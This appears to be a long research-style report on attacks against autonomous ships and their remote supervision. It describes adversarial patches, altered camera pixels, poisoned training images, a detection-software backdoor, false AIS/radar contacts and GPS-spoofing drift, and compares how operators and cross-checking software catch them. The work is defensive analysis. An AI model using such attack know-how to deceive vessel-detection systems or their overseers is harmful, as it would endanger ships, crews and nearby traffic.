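Suppose each adjustment is 0.3, and someone broadcasts a false AIS report of a tanker. The ordinary software gives the tanker a confidence score of 0.7. The radar and camera detect nothing at the reported position, so the tanker fails all three checks and its score falls to 0. An attacker who places a buoy there might pass the first two checks, but a buoy's radar echo is much too small for a tanker.

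The researchers then tried to make the system accept vessels that did not exist. The table gives the average error in confidence, where 0 means the system completely rejected the false contacts.

| Attack | Ordinary software | With cross-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Patch in the camera picture | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Three false contacts | 0.80 | 0.69 |
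| Five false contacts | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Cross-checking worked perfectly against a patch that fooled only the camera and against a single false contact, but it was much less effective against three or five false contacts. Walter and colleagues argue that more false contacts give the system more information, and the error fell slightly between three and five, but both results were much worse than with one. This is probably because a false AIS report and a false radar echo can confirm each other if they are close together. When the attack altered pixels, compressing the images gave a lower error (0.33) than cross-checking, although compression can also erase small or distant vessels.

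All these attacks made nonexistent vessels appear. The flag and the patch of 2023 hid real ones. That error is more dangerous for a ship under way, and the 2025 experiments did not test it. Cross-checking should help if the hidden vessel is a ferry, because radar and AIS would still agree about it. A small fishing boat without AIS is a harder case. If a patch hid it from the camera, only radar would detect it, and the system might treat the echo as suspicious and lower its score.

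The system keeps doubtful contacts and shows their scores to the remote operator, who can investigate. This is a sensible role for a person, but the experiments measured the scores and not what operators did with them. An operator who has learnt that low scores usually mean false contacts could easily disregard the fishing boat.

Plymouth researchers have since widened the testing beyond the vessel. *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology* describes penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) on real AI and remote operations centre systems. This is closer to how an attacker would proceed, since an attacker can target both the camera and the control room.

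### Which attacks are likely

Attackers may not bother with an attack even if it would work. Per Håkon Meland, Dag Atle Nesheim and Ørnulf Jan Rødseth tried to estimate whether they would in *Keeping the human element to secure autonomous shipping operations*, their 2023 risk analysis of European waterways, which covered cranes as well as ships. They described the operations in the Unified Modeling Language, a standard set of diagrams for showing the parts of a system and how they interact. They divided each mission into phases and concentrated on critical situations in which the automation and the human operators depend on each other. In the fjord, such situations would include a ferry's approach and the loss of the link.

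Likelihood was the difficult part to estimate, because there have been hardly any attacks on unmanned ships. The estimates probably rest on a method that researchers at the same Norwegian institute, SINTEF, had developed for this problem in *Assessing cyber threats for storyless systems*. It bases likelihood on which attackers exist, what opportunities they have, what means the attack requires and what would motivate them. All three men had already worked with means, opportunity and motivation in *Updated cyber risk assessment for the maritime industry* (2021), a report on maritime digital certificates by Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues.

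A ransom attack on the container ship is a concern. Some criminal groups make their living from such attacks. The ship sails to a timetable and is always connected, and the attackers need only one working account. The owner loses money every hour the ship is idle.

Attacks meant to deny service or to injure scored highest in every phase. Meland and his co-authors note that this fits the general trend in shipping and many other sectors, where criminals disrupt a business and demand a ransom to stop. This convincingly explains the high score for denial of service. It explains the score for injury less well, because criminals who want money have little reason to hurt people, although a credible threat to run a ship into a ferry would let them demand a larger ransom.

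The ranking matters for human control because the two aims call for different responses. A supervisor who stops the ship whenever something looks wrong protects it well against an attacker who wants a collision, but helps one who wants the ship idle.

These scores are structured judgements, not frequencies, and they predate the current AI tools. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not fundamentally change their goals. If so, the motives in the study still hold, but attacks now take less time and effort. That should raise the estimates for intrusions through suppliers and control centres much more than for a patch or a flag, which somebody still has to bring within sight of the ship.

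### The public record

None of these studies, reviews or warnings reports an AI-enabled attack on an unmanned ship outside a test. The closest case is the Plymouth collision, which was caused by the people controlling the throttle.

Most recorded cyberattacks on shipping have been ordinary attacks on a crewed industry. Pijpker and McCombie (2026) summarise two earlier counts. A 2022 review lists 16 cyberattacks, one of them only a demonstration by researchers. Five of the 16 involved vessels, including attacks on navigation systems, a ransomware attack and a phishing attack. A 2021 analysis covers 90 publicly reported attacks over 20 years, along with 15 demonstrations. Both counts predate the AI-assisted intrusions of late 2026.

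The lack of a known case is little reassurance, because there are few large unmanned ships to attack. A company that finds an intruder in its network may also be unable to tell whether a person or an AI agent entered the commands.

The last table lists what a supervisor could see and do in each kind of attack. Its entries are inferences from how the systems work, because the Plymouth trials tested the software's response and not a supervisor's. They assume that the link is working and that the intruder has not altered the supervisor's other sources of information.

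| Attack | What the supervisor could see | What the supervisor could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted break-in at a supplier or the control centre | Probably nothing on the navigation display; network monitoring might raise an alert | Have the suspect account or computer isolated, and watch the ship more closely |
| Ransomware or another attack that denies service | Locked screens, missing data or a stopped engine | Put the ship into its fallback state if it still responds, and warn nearby traffic |
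| False commands to the rudder or engine | A turn or change of speed that nobody ordered | Use an override that bypasses the compromised system |
| Backdoor in the detection software, with a trigger on a vessel | A vessel on camera or radar that the software has not marked | Take over and steer clear |
| Patch that hides a vessel from the camera software | An unmarked vessel, perhaps with a strange pattern on it | Take over and steer clear |
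| Altered pixels in the camera feed | Possibly no visible change in the picture, but an unmarked vessel | Take over, and treat the ship's computers as compromised |
| False AIS or radar contacts | A contact that the camera does not show; several false contacts may appear to confirm each other | Reject the unnecessary turn, and ask the traffic service what its radar shows |
| False satellite position | A shoreline on radar or camera that does not match the chart | Stop, or steer by radar and camera |

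## Noticing an attack: what people and software each catch

A supervisor can respond to an attack only after noticing that something is wrong. A false position or a false vessel does not make any equipment fail, so it shows up as a disagreement between two sources of information. If the satellite receiver places the container ship in the middle of the fjord while radar shows the northern shore half a mile too close, at least one of them is wrong. Cross-checking works only if whatever corrupts one source does not also corrupt the other.

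Several screens on a ship's bridge can easily depend on the same source for their position. In May 2022 the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar was passing through the Great Barrier Reef with a pilot aboard when one of its three GPS units began to give false positions, probably because of a faulty antenna. The chart display, the radars and the AIS then all showed the ship in the wrong place, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024). The pilot carried a portable unit that could have given an independent position, but had not set it up to do so. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef that ships normally pass at about 1,500 metres. Then the pilot noticed that a light on the reef looked red, a colour it shows only towards dangerous water, and ordered a turn.

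There was no attacker, and comparing the three GPS units would have exposed the faulty one. The same comparison would do little to detect spoofing, because a false signal that affects one receiver will usually affect the other two.

### A drift of half a knot

Suppose an attacker makes the container ship's reported satellite position drift south at 0.5 knots. The navigation software steers north to compensate, so the ship appears to stay on its route on the chart but is actually 185 metres off it after 12 minutes and 463 metres off after 30. At 12 knots, the correction turns the bow by less than two and a half degrees, which an operator could easily attribute to a current.

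Radar can reveal the drift because it doesn't rely on satellites. If the route passes 1,500 metres from a lighthouse on the northern shore, and the ship gets there 12 minutes after the drift begins, the radar will measure 1,315 metres. To detect the drift, a person or program has to work out from the chart how far away the lighthouse should be and compare the two distances.

Radar and charts never agree perfectly, so the comparison needs a threshold below which it ignores a difference. The ship also keeps drifting between one check and the next. At worst, therefore:

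*error when noticed = threshold + drift speed × time between checks*

With a threshold of 50 metres, an operator who takes a radar range every 15 minutes might not notice the drift until the ship is 281 metres off its route. A program that checks every second would detect it at about 50 metres, just over three minutes after it began. If there is a shoal 250 metres north of the route, the program would give a warning in time, but the operator might notice the drift too late.

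gHale (2026), in *Understanding Cybersecurity on a Ship*, reports a similar warning from Anna Raymaker, who studies maritime security at Georgia Tech. If a false position stays close to the true one, no alarm sounds, and by the time the mariner realises, a large ship may be unable to turn away. An attacker could choose an even slower drift, but at a tenth of a knot the ship would take 81 minutes to reach the shoal's distance from the route, and by then it would be 16 miles further on.

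### What crews notice

Most evidence on whether people make these comparisons comes from crewed ships. Shaw (2025), in *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*, notes that aircraft have electronic sources of position that do not depend on satellites, such as radio beacons, while ships have few. Shaw adds that the precise position on an electronic chart remains compelling even to mariners who suspect it is wrong.

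*Analysis of human reliability in detecting GPS spoofing on ECDIS* (2025) estimates a navigator's reliability in detecting spoofing on the electronic chart at 0.674 in congested waters, which means a navigator would miss about one attack in three. But this estimate comes from combining raters' judgements about what makes errors likely, not from observing navigators.

*Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (Kurt, Farag and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In this study, 61 certificated seafarers took a ship through the Istanbul Strait on a full-mission simulator, which reproduces a ship's bridge and the view from it. A control group received a routine briefing, while a test group received one on situation awareness during cyberattacks, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. At a set time in the run,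 the satellite position became false. The researchers recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG), tracked where participants looked, collected participants' own accounts and combined several aspects of performance into an index.

The briefed group had a higher performance index (p < 0.001), and a larger share of its members completed the passage safely. They were more vigilant according to the EEG (p = 0.027) and showed less stress and a lower workload. They relied less on the main electronic display and made more independent checks. They also reported noticing odd equipment behaviour more often and being more suspicious of it (p = 0.006 and p = 0.004). These p-values mean that differences at least this large would be unlikely if the briefing had no effect, but they do not measure how many groundings a briefing would prevent.

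Kurt and colleagues compared two briefings, not people with software. The participants stood on a bridge with a window, in a strait where both shores are close, and the test group had just been briefed on cyberattacks. A remote operator has no window and may have been trained a year earlier. Both groups also faced a real attack, so extra suspicion could only help them. When there is no attack, the same suspicion might lead an operator to distrust equipment that is working properly. Still, a control centre could easily give a briefing before a ship enters waters where interference is common, though it might not keep working after many repetitions.

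#### The MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the MSC Antonia, a 304-metre container ship, ran aground near Jeddah on its way from Sudan. The day before, a British agency that monitors merchant shipping had said vessels in the Red Sea were reporting hours of satellite interference (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*).

The false positions were blatant. The ship's AIS data contained large jumps, including one to a place some 80 kilometres inland (Maritime Risk International, *Spoofing grounding*, 2025). Raymaker writes in a Georgia Tech article (2026) that the ship seemed to the navigators to have jumped hundreds of miles south and set off in a new direction. The crew became disoriented, the ship grounded, and the salvage took more than five weeks.

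The crew probably knew that something was wrong, because no navigator would believe a position 80 kilometres inland. But to find the ship's true position, they needed radar ranges or bearings on the shore, and needed to trust them more than the chart display. This is why an attack that an analyst at the tracking company Pole Star Global called "unsophisticated" could still put a large ship aground.

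This explanation comes from researchers and tracking companies, not from an official inquiry. Tracking data record what the ship broadcast, but not when the officers became suspicious or what else they looked at. The case is therefore good evidence that false positions can mislead a crew, though it reveals little about exactly how.

Other crews have detected false signals. INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, describes a false AIS vessel that appeared suddenly and moved like a real ship. Its position would have forced the ship receiving the signal to turn into Iranian waters. The deception failed because the false vessel had no radar echo and the crew could not see it through binoculars.

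### The emergencies that crews train for

Sailors practise constantly for fires and floods, which they can see. In *Batten the Hatches*, Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues (2026) examined whether that preparation carries over to cyberattacks. They interviewed 20 people who work on US military ships, 15 of them from the Coast Guard. Sixteen also talked through three imagined incidents: GPS spoofing in clear weather, a loss of propulsion control in heavy traffic, and the failure of all electronic navigation in a busy channel at night.

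Fifteen of the 16 participants would make the ship safe before looking for a cause, for instance by slowing down or heading for open water. Ten would prepare the anchor, and 12 would switch to a backup system. They would then investigate, mostly by looking for physical damage (15) or restarting the equipment (10). One participant said, "I'd assume it was anything but cyber at first."

This order of work works fairly well against a cyberattack once the crew knows something is wrong, because slowing down helps whatever the cause. Von Brock and colleagues worry that this order also delays containment, because an intruder in the propulsion system keeps control while engineers search for a broken part. gHale reports such an intrusion in the summer of 2026, when hackers reached the propulsion system of the supertanker VL Prosperity as it approached the Texas coast.

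The greater difficulty is that the procedure starts only after a visible failure. Asked how they would recognise a cyberattack, 18 of the 20 interviewees described obvious malfunctions, and only six stressed cross-checking. Yet 12 named navigation equipment among the most serious weaknesses of a modern ship. A drifting satellite position does not look like a malfunction, so a crew that waits for a malfunction may never switch to its backups.

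Their training does little to change this. Thirteen described training for physical threats as robust, and one recalled drills several times a day. But 17 called their cybersecurity training absent, poor or a low priority, and 18 said it did not distinguish office computers from the systems that steer and propel the ship. Civilian crews seem no better prepared. For *A Sea of Cyber Threats*, Raymaker, Kumar and colleagues (2025) interviewed mostly civilian mariners, ten of whom had encountered cyber incidents. Many said that their training dealt almost entirely with fraudulent emails and USB drives, and that their ships carried no paper charts.

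These findings rest on what people say they would do. The military sample was small, came largely through the researchers' contacts and could not discuss classified procedures. The count of six may also be too pessimistic, because a navigator who takes radar ranges out of habit might not think to mention them as a defence against hackers. But a remote operator ashore who has never stood a watch at sea will have that habit only if someone teaches it.

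### Letting software make the comparison

Software can compare sources continuously, whether or not anything seems wrong. The cross-checking system that Walter and colleagues built from Bauza's recordings does this for every vessel its sensors report. Radar gives a vessel's distance and bearing, while a camera gives only its place in a flat picture, so the software first calculates where in the picture a radar contact should appear. To allow for error, it treats a match as more likely to be genuine the closer it is to that point.

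The researchers measured success by the reduction in loss, the average squared difference between the system's confidence and the truth. Squaring makes large mistakes count for more. Cross-checking completely rejected a camera patch and a single false contact. It cut the loss by 35 per cent for altered pixels, 20 per cent for three false contacts and 29 per cent for five.

The system also did well in 300 scenes without an attack. Its loss for real vessels was 29 per cent lower than that of the ordinary software, since a real vessel usually shows up on more than one sensor. However, its scores varied more. Their spread implies that at least one real vessel ended with a confidence below 0.23, although the ordinary software reports nothing below 0.3. A few real vessels could therefore become easier to dismiss even though the average improved.

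Each calculation took about 0.28 seconds instead of 0.10, which is still fast enough, because a ship at 12 knots moves less than two metres in that time.

The tests did not include poisoned training pictures, the method behind the collision in the Plymouth trials, or attempts to crash the system by flooding it with contacts. Walter and colleagues expect cross-checking to help against poisoning. That is plausible as long as the radar works, but they have not measured the effect.

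More important for the ship in the fjord, the system checks the positions of other vessels but not the ship's own. AIS reports place each ferry on the chart, while radar measures its distance from the ship. After 12 minutes of drift, every ferry's AIS report would lie 185 metres from its radar echo, always in the same direction. The existing checks might then mark all the ferries as less reliable, even though their AIS positions are correct. A program designed to look for a shared offset could instead detect that the ship's own position was wrong. It would fail if the false signal had shifted the ferries' receivers by the same amount.

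### Why most alarms would be false

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, if attacks are rare enough. Suppose there is one attack in every 10,000 hours that a ship spends at sea, which is about 14 months of continuous sailing. The detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the hours without one. In 10,000 hours it will raise 0.95 true alarms on average and about 100 false ones:

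*share of alarms that are false = 100 ÷ (100 + 0.95) ≈ 99%*

The operator would get a false alarm from the ship roughly every four days and a true one about every 14 months. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows how often attackers will target unmanned ships, but they can show which improvements would help.

| Change to the example | True alarms in 10,000 hours | False alarms in 10,000 hours | Share false |
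|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 100 | 99% |
| The detector catches every attack | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% an hour | 0.95 | 10 | 91% |
| Two independent detectors must both raise an alarm | 0.90 | 1 | 53% |
| Attacks occur once in 100 hours | 95 | 99 | 51% |

Catching more attacks hardly changes how far the operator can trust an alarm. Requiring two detectors to agree makes alarms much more reliable, but it also means missing about 10 per cent of attacks instead of 5. The gain in reliability depends on the detectors making their mistakes independently. If heavy rain disturbs both the camera and the radar, the two will often be wrong together.

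The last row represents waters with frequent interference, such as the Red Sea in May 2025, where about half of the same detector's alarms would be true. An operator who knows about the interference should therefore take an alarm more seriously than one who does not, and the software could display the area's recent warnings beside the alarm.

False alarms take up the operator's time and lead the operator to expect the next alarm to be false. As the Rosco Poplar approached the reef, a traffic-service operator ashore saw an unusual grounding alert for the ship. ATSB found that the operator judged the alert to be an error, so nobody ashore warned the pilot. The ship's malfunctioning GPS had both put it in danger and made the alert look odd.

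### Which anomalies suit a person

Software is best suited to catching slow drifts and small shifts that affect several ships at once. Finding a drift means repeating the same subtraction thousands of times, and an operator who looks at one ship at a time could miss a small shift across several. Software should also reject impossible jumps. A ship at 12 knots covers about 370 metres in a minute, so a program can reject a sudden jump to a position 80 kilometres inland without using AI.

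People are more useful once two sources disagree, because the disagreement does not show which of them is false. Software can side with the majority, but it will then reject a correct camera image if an attacker has faked both an AIS report and a radar echo. A person can look for evidence that nobody programmed the system to use. The operator might call the supposed tanker by radio, or ask why a tanker would stop in a ferry lane. Ron Fabela of ABS Consulting argued similarly, on a panel held by the maritime publisher Riviera, that AI can supply information faster but human operators bring the context. That is a professional's opinion, and nobody seems to have compared people and software on the same attacks at sea.

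The person in these examples is usually aboard. The Rosco Poplar's pilot saw a red light, and the crew in INTERTANKO's case used binoculars. When electronic navigation failed in the imagined incident, five of the 16 military sailors would have steered by "seaman's eye", judging the ship's position by looking outside. An operator ashore cannot see the ship's surroundings directly, feel an unfamiliar vibration, or send an engineer to check whether the rudder has moved. A good camera may show the red light if nobody has tampered with the picture.

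Being aboard does not guarantee that a crew will notice a problem either. The ferry Marco Polo lost its GPS signal off Sweden in October 2023, in darkness and patches of thick fog. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) found that the officers were relying on a single method of navigation. The ship struck a shoal, sailed on and ran hard aground 11 minutes later. The crew did not realise at first that it had grounded. A remote operator who compared radar with the chart would have had a better chance of preventing the accident than officers aboard who did not.

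People ashore can also notice things that a crew cannot. INTERTANKO describes a tanker that sailed from Mombasa to Kuwait without incident. Its next charterers rejected it because a public tracking website showed it calling in Iran, where it had never been. Someone had falsified its AIS signal, and nothing on the bridge had looked wrong. A control centre that compared the ship's own reports with the public track could have noticed the discrepancy while the ship was still at sea.

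## Taking over the ship or bringing it to a safe state

After an operator notices that the radar disagrees with the satellite position, somebody still has to work out what is wrong, choose a response, send it and make sure the ship has carried it out. An attacker or ordinary human error can disrupt any of these steps. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, found that unsafe actions by human controllers cluster in handovers and emergencies, and an attack can easily cause both at once.

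### From suspicion to confirmation

Suppose the container ship's reported position has been drifting south for 12 minutes, and radar shows the lighthouse 185 metres closer than the chart does. The operator may learn this from an alert or by taking a radar range. Either way, the warning has to come from equipment the attacker has not reached, and the operator needs permission to act before anyone has proved there is an attack.

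The operator then has to find out which parts of the ship still work. This does not require identifying the attacker, or even deciding whether there is one. One quick test is to order a turn of five degrees to the left, away from the northern shore. If the lighthouse shifts five degrees to the right in the camera picture, the command has arrived, the ship has turned and the picture is probably live.

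False alarms can make assessment much harder. Astrov and Bauk (2024), in *Simulating a Cyber-Attack on the Mass Thruster Controllers at Low-Speed Motion*, recount that in June 2017 the tanker Atria's GPS placed it near an airport on the Black Sea coast. Navigation systems showed at least 20 nearby ships in the same spot, which caused many of them to sound false collision alarms. Astrov and Bauk add that if nobody is aboard, only the control centre or the ship's automation can double-check the position.

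After assessing the ship, the operator has five broad choices.

| Response | When it suits | What has to be sound | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the ship alone | The odd reading does not affect how the ship moves | The evidence that the ship is safe | The attack continues |
| Correct one input | One source is false and the rest of the ship works | The source that replaces it | The ship steers by the worse of two sources |
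| Take control | The software is misjudging the traffic | The operator's picture, the link and the override | The operator causes a danger that the software would have avoided |
| Isolate a system | An intruder is in a computer that the ship can do without | The operator's knowledge of what depends on it | The ship loses a function it needs |
| Order the fallback state | Nobody can tell which systems to trust | The sensors and controls that the fallback uses | The ship stops in a dangerous place |

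In the fjord, correcting the input is probably best. The operator can tell the navigation system to ignore the satellite position and locate the ship by radar, while the software keeps avoiding the ferries. Taking control would not help if the operator then steered by the chart display, which shows the same false position.

Before isolating a system, an operator needs to know what else depends on it. Holt's *When the Hacker Comes Aboard* describes a container ship on which the monitoring company CyberOwl found remote-access malware on the business computers. Somebody had improperly connected a cargo system to the same network. CyberOwl found no evidence that the intruder was interested in the cargo system, and the malware would have had to get past several barriers to cause physical harm. The cargo computers work out how to load the ship and distribute its weight, so disconnecting them at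 sea would probably do little harm, but disconnecting them halfway through loading might be harmful. An operator with a list of what each computer does could decide within a minute whether to disconnect them.

The chosen command has to bypass the system the operator distrusts and lock it out. Otherwise the navigation software will steer back towards its false route as soon as the operator stops steering.

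Finally, the operator has to confirm that the order took effect. An intruder in the engine computer could make it report a running engine as stopped, so the operator has to check by other means. If, several minutes after the order to stop, the radar range to a headland in front of the ship is still falling by 370 metres a minute, the ship is still moving at 12 knots and the engine has not stopped, whatever its display shows. The traffic service can make the same check with its own radar.

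### Seven navigators judge the software

In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023), researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology used a full-mission ship simulator to test how well people assess a situation and choose a response. They told seven senior deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, that they were in a remote operations centre and in charge of eight ships. When the software on one ship needed a person to check its plan, it raised a red flag, and the student went to that ship's simulated bridge, which had a 120-degree view, radar and two electronic charts.

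One of the charts showed the software's proposed manoeuvre as a dotted red line. The student had one to two minutes to judge the proposal before the ship began the manoeuvre, and could take over if the proposal was poor. In some situations the proposal was to hold course and speed. Each student faced the same eight situations in random order, for a total of 56 runs.

The researchers took the situations from 1,010 recorded ferry crossings in Storfjorden, a Norwegian fjord. An experienced navigator, not an AI, had decided on the proposals in advance, although the students did not know this. Half of the proposals were deliberately poor. Independent experts had judged whether each situation needed an intervention.

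Two of the researchers later compared the students' decisions with the experts' judgements, using three measures:

*sensitivity = necessary interventions made in time ÷ all runs that needed an intervention*

*specificity = runs correctly left alone ÷ all runs that needed no intervention*

*accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions*

An operator scored on sensitivity alone could get a perfect 1 by taking over every time, but their specificity would be 0 and the software would be pointless.

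The three measures happened to be equal across the 56 runs, and the error counts imply that they were no higher than 0.75. One student intervened needlessly in three situations, and five students intervened needlessly in the same situation. Even if one run belongs to both counts, the students made at least seven needless interventions. They missed exactly as many necessary interventions as they made needless ones, so they missed at least seven of the 28, or a quarter, even though the software had alerted them each time.

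#### Easy situations and hard ones

Accuracy varied widely between situations. In one, all seven students correctly intervened, for an accuracy of 1.0. In another, accuracy was 0.29 because five of the seven took over from a plan that the experts considered good. There, a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship although the collision regulations required the ferry to hold its course, which probably made both the traffic and the software's plan harder to interpret.

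Two of those five needless interventions brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel. In interviews afterwards, the students involved were unaware of this and believed they had understood the situation and acted well. A needless takeover can therefore create a danger without the operator noticing. During an attack, the operator might well blame the intruder for a close encounter that the operator had caused.

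The students also differed in how often they intervened. One intervened in seven of the eight situations, catching all four poor proposals but overriding three of the four good ones, for a specificity of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.63. Another intervened only twice, so missed at least half of the poor proposals. If a control centre employed both, its defence would vary greatly depending on who was on watch.

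Some of the needless interventions were less serious than they appear from the scores. Several students took over because they wanted to make a manoeuvre as soon as possible. The fastest intervention came after 15 seconds. A button to make the software start the manoeuvre at once would have satisfied an impatient student while leaving the software in control of the ship.

#### Understanding and explanation

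The students' ratings of how easy it was to understand the software's reasoning ranged from 21 to 78 per cent, with a mean of 59. The researchers found no clear connection between these ratings and accuracy. With only seven participants, they could easily have missed a modest one, but the result is a reason not to treat an operator's confidence as evidence that an override was right.

When two ships approached from the right, students wrongly thought that the software would pass in front of both. The dotted line led behind the first ship, then turned left to give the second more room. All seven wanted to be able to fast-forward the situation to see how the manoeuvre would turn out, and three wanted the chart to mark which vessels the software had taken into account. Like the boxes on Bauza's camera picture, those marks could reveal a ferry that the software had missed.

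But more explanation does not always help. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) tested extra labels, diagrams and simulations with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the displays that helped them foresee what would happen next. However, the displays did not improve every aspect of situation awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decisions. An attacker could make that passivity worse by falsifying the ship's position, because the simulation would then show the ship passing safely down the fjord.

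#### What the results mean for an attack

The Storfjorden experiment did not simulate a cyberattack. The charts, radar and view were accurate, and only the proposed manoeuvres were poor. Students who also had to doubt their instruments would probably have done worse. But an attacker may cause a much cruder error, such as a turn straight towards the rocks, which should be easier to reject than the experiment's poor proposals, none of which would have led to a collision. The experiment also began with an alert, so it did not test whether anyone would notice an attack that triggered none.

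Bad proposals would also be much rarer in service than in the simulator. Suppose an operator's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75, and 10 of 1,000 proposals are bad. The operator will stop seven or eight of the bad ones and needlessly override about 248 good ones. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because the researchers chose mostly difficult traffic and the students did well in simple situations. But it suggests that a supervisor who takes over whenever in doubt could cause more danger than the attacks would. In heavy traffic, it may be safer to correct one input or slow down than to take the controls.

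### Where a stopped ship is safe

If the operator cannot tell which systems to trust, the only option left is to put the ship into its fallback state. The operator can order this from shore, or the ship's software can start it when the link fails, equipment breaks down or the ship leaves the limits its designers set. The automatic trigger is essential if an attacker cuts the link, because orders from shore can no longer reach the ship.

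Stopping works well in open water. A ship drifting at one knot from 20 nautical miles offshore takes 20 hours to reach land, which is often enough time for a tug to arrive or engineers to restore the link. In the middle of a fjord three miles wide, the same drift would put the ship ashore in an hour and a half, and about six ferries would have to avoid it in the meantime. In a narrow strait, a three-knot current would carry it onto a shoal 300 metres away in just over three minutes.

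A ship with no power can be in great danger even without an attacker. In 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky's generators shut down in a storm off Norway after alarms for low lubricating oil. The ship lost all propulsion and drifted rapidly towards land.

Holding position is safer than drifting, but it requires an accurate position reading. If the reported position drifts south at half a knot, the thrusters will push the ship north at half a knot to compensate. If the shore lies to the north, the ship will move towards it while appearing motionless on the chart. An attacker who controls the satellite signal can therefore steer a ship whose fallback state relies on satellite navigation.

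The ship could instead use radar to keep a set distance from the shore. Astrov and Bauk describe how it could also calculate its movement from a mathematical model and its onboard sensors. This works only if the model accounts accurately for wind and current. Small errors also add up, so the method would be more useful for getting out of a strait than for crossing an ocean.

#### Causing a stop on purpose

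Some attackers would want the ship to stop. A criminal seeking a ransom could jam the link whenever the container ship left port, without breaking into any system, and a ship that always stops when it loses contact would never get far. An attacker could also wait to jam the link until the ship was in the ferry lane. The attacker would also need to create a false obstacle to stop a vessel like Bauza, which sails on when it loses contact.

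Symes, Blanco-Davis and colleagues (2024), in *The survivability of autonomous vessels from cyber-attacks*, reviewed 67 documents and concluded that automated vessels are highly susceptible to attack and have little ability to recover. They write that attacks on AIS or radar could leave such a vessel "dead in the water". A fallback state that consists of stopping would leave it in much the same condition. They also argue that a ship survives only if it stays afloat and can still do its job. By that standard, a ship that stops safely every time somebody jams its link does not survive. Much of their evidence comes from shipping companies and crewed ships, because there was little published research on attacks against autonomous ones.

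Designers can make a forced stop less attractive to an attacker by planning different responses for different places and failures. If the container ship loses only its link in open water, it could continue slowly along its approved route. In the fjord, it could continue to a waiting area away from the ferries and use radar to hold its position there. In a narrow strait, it might have to pass through before stopping.

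Each of these plans leaves the ship sailing unsupervised for a time, which an attacker could also exploit, for instance with a pattern like the one in the Plymouth trials. A ship that keeps sailing after losing contact therefore needs better protection against deception than one that stops. If its sensors seem unreliable as well as its link, continuing may be more dangerous than stopping, even in a ferry lane.

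A ship whose engine or rudder no longer responds to commands has fewer options. It may need a separate way to cut the engine, an anchor if the water is shallow enough, and a tug nearby. Owners have to arrange the tug before the voyage, because one sent for during the three minutes in the strait would arrive too late.

### The VL Prosperity

Hackers broke into the networks of several crewed ships in 2026, and one case gives some idea of what people aboard contribute. In August the VL Prosperity, a 333-metre supertanker, was carrying about 2.3 million barrels of crude oil from Egypt to Texas, according to *The Tanker Cyberattacks and the Exposed Merchant Fleet*.

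Mehr, a state-linked Iranian news agency, gave the most dramatic account of the attack, citing an unnamed crew member. MarineLink's *U.S. Bound Tankers Hacked, says USCG* (2026) relays Mehr's claims that hackers reduced the flow of cooling water to the engine, increased the engine's speed, disabled the fuel and engine-oil tank, and knocked out communications for 30 hours. *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Mehr dated the attack to 7 August and placed it in the Strait of Gibraltar.

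The American authorities described something much milder. Coast Guard and FBI specialists boarded one ship in the Gulf of Mexico on 21 August and another on 24 August. The Coast Guard blamed "foreign cyber actors" for compromising the first ship's network but knew of "no reports of operational disruptions" and no danger to the crew. It would not confirm to Greig that this ship was the VL Prosperity, although other reports say it was. The cybersecurity agency CISA said the attackers did not appear to have taken control of the ships.

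gCaptain's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026) reports a third account, which Bloomberg published in October. Unnamed American officials told Bloomberg that investigators had found evidence that hackers temporarily accessed the tanker's propulsion system as it approached Texas. They did not yet know how long the hackers had access or what they could have controlled.

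Bloomberg's account is compatible with the official statement, because hackers can get into a propulsion system without interfering with it, but it does not confirm Mehr's claims about the engine. Bloomberg also reported that the ship had lost communications before the boarding, which supports part of Mehr's story but not its figure of 30 hours. The two accounts place the intrusion on opposite sides of the Atlantic, so they may describe different stages of it, or one may be wrong. None of the reports establishes that the hackers used AI.

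#### What the crew could do

The ship reached the Texas coast and anchored off Galveston, but nobody has published a full account of what the crew did, so the case cannot prove that they saved it. Svante Einarsson, DNV's head of cyber security, told Bloomberg that most vessels can fall back on other systems that let the crew carry on. This fits an earlier case from 2019, also in *The Tanker Cyberattacks*, in which malware badly degraded the computers of a ship bound for New York while its essential controls kept working. That crew had known the ship's security was poor, with shared passwords and no antivirus software, so having people aboard had not prevented the problem.

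Whether or not Mehr's claims are true, they are useful for working out what an unmanned ship would need. The table compares what a crew could do with what designers would have to provide in its place. The entries are inferences from how ships work, not findings from the investigation.

| Event | What a crew could do | What an unmanned ship would need |
|---|---|---|
| The flow of cooling water falls | Read a gauge on the pipe and adjust a valve by hand | Temperature sensors and engine protection that are separate from the ship's network |
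| The engine speeds up without an order | Hear the change and stop the engine from the engine room | A speed limiter and a fuel cut-off that no network command can disable |
| Communications fail for 30 hours | Keep a lookout and sail on | A second, independent link and a plan for a long voyage without supervision |
| Investigators have to board | Lower a ladder and run the ship while they work | A safe way aboard and people who can operate the ship by hand |

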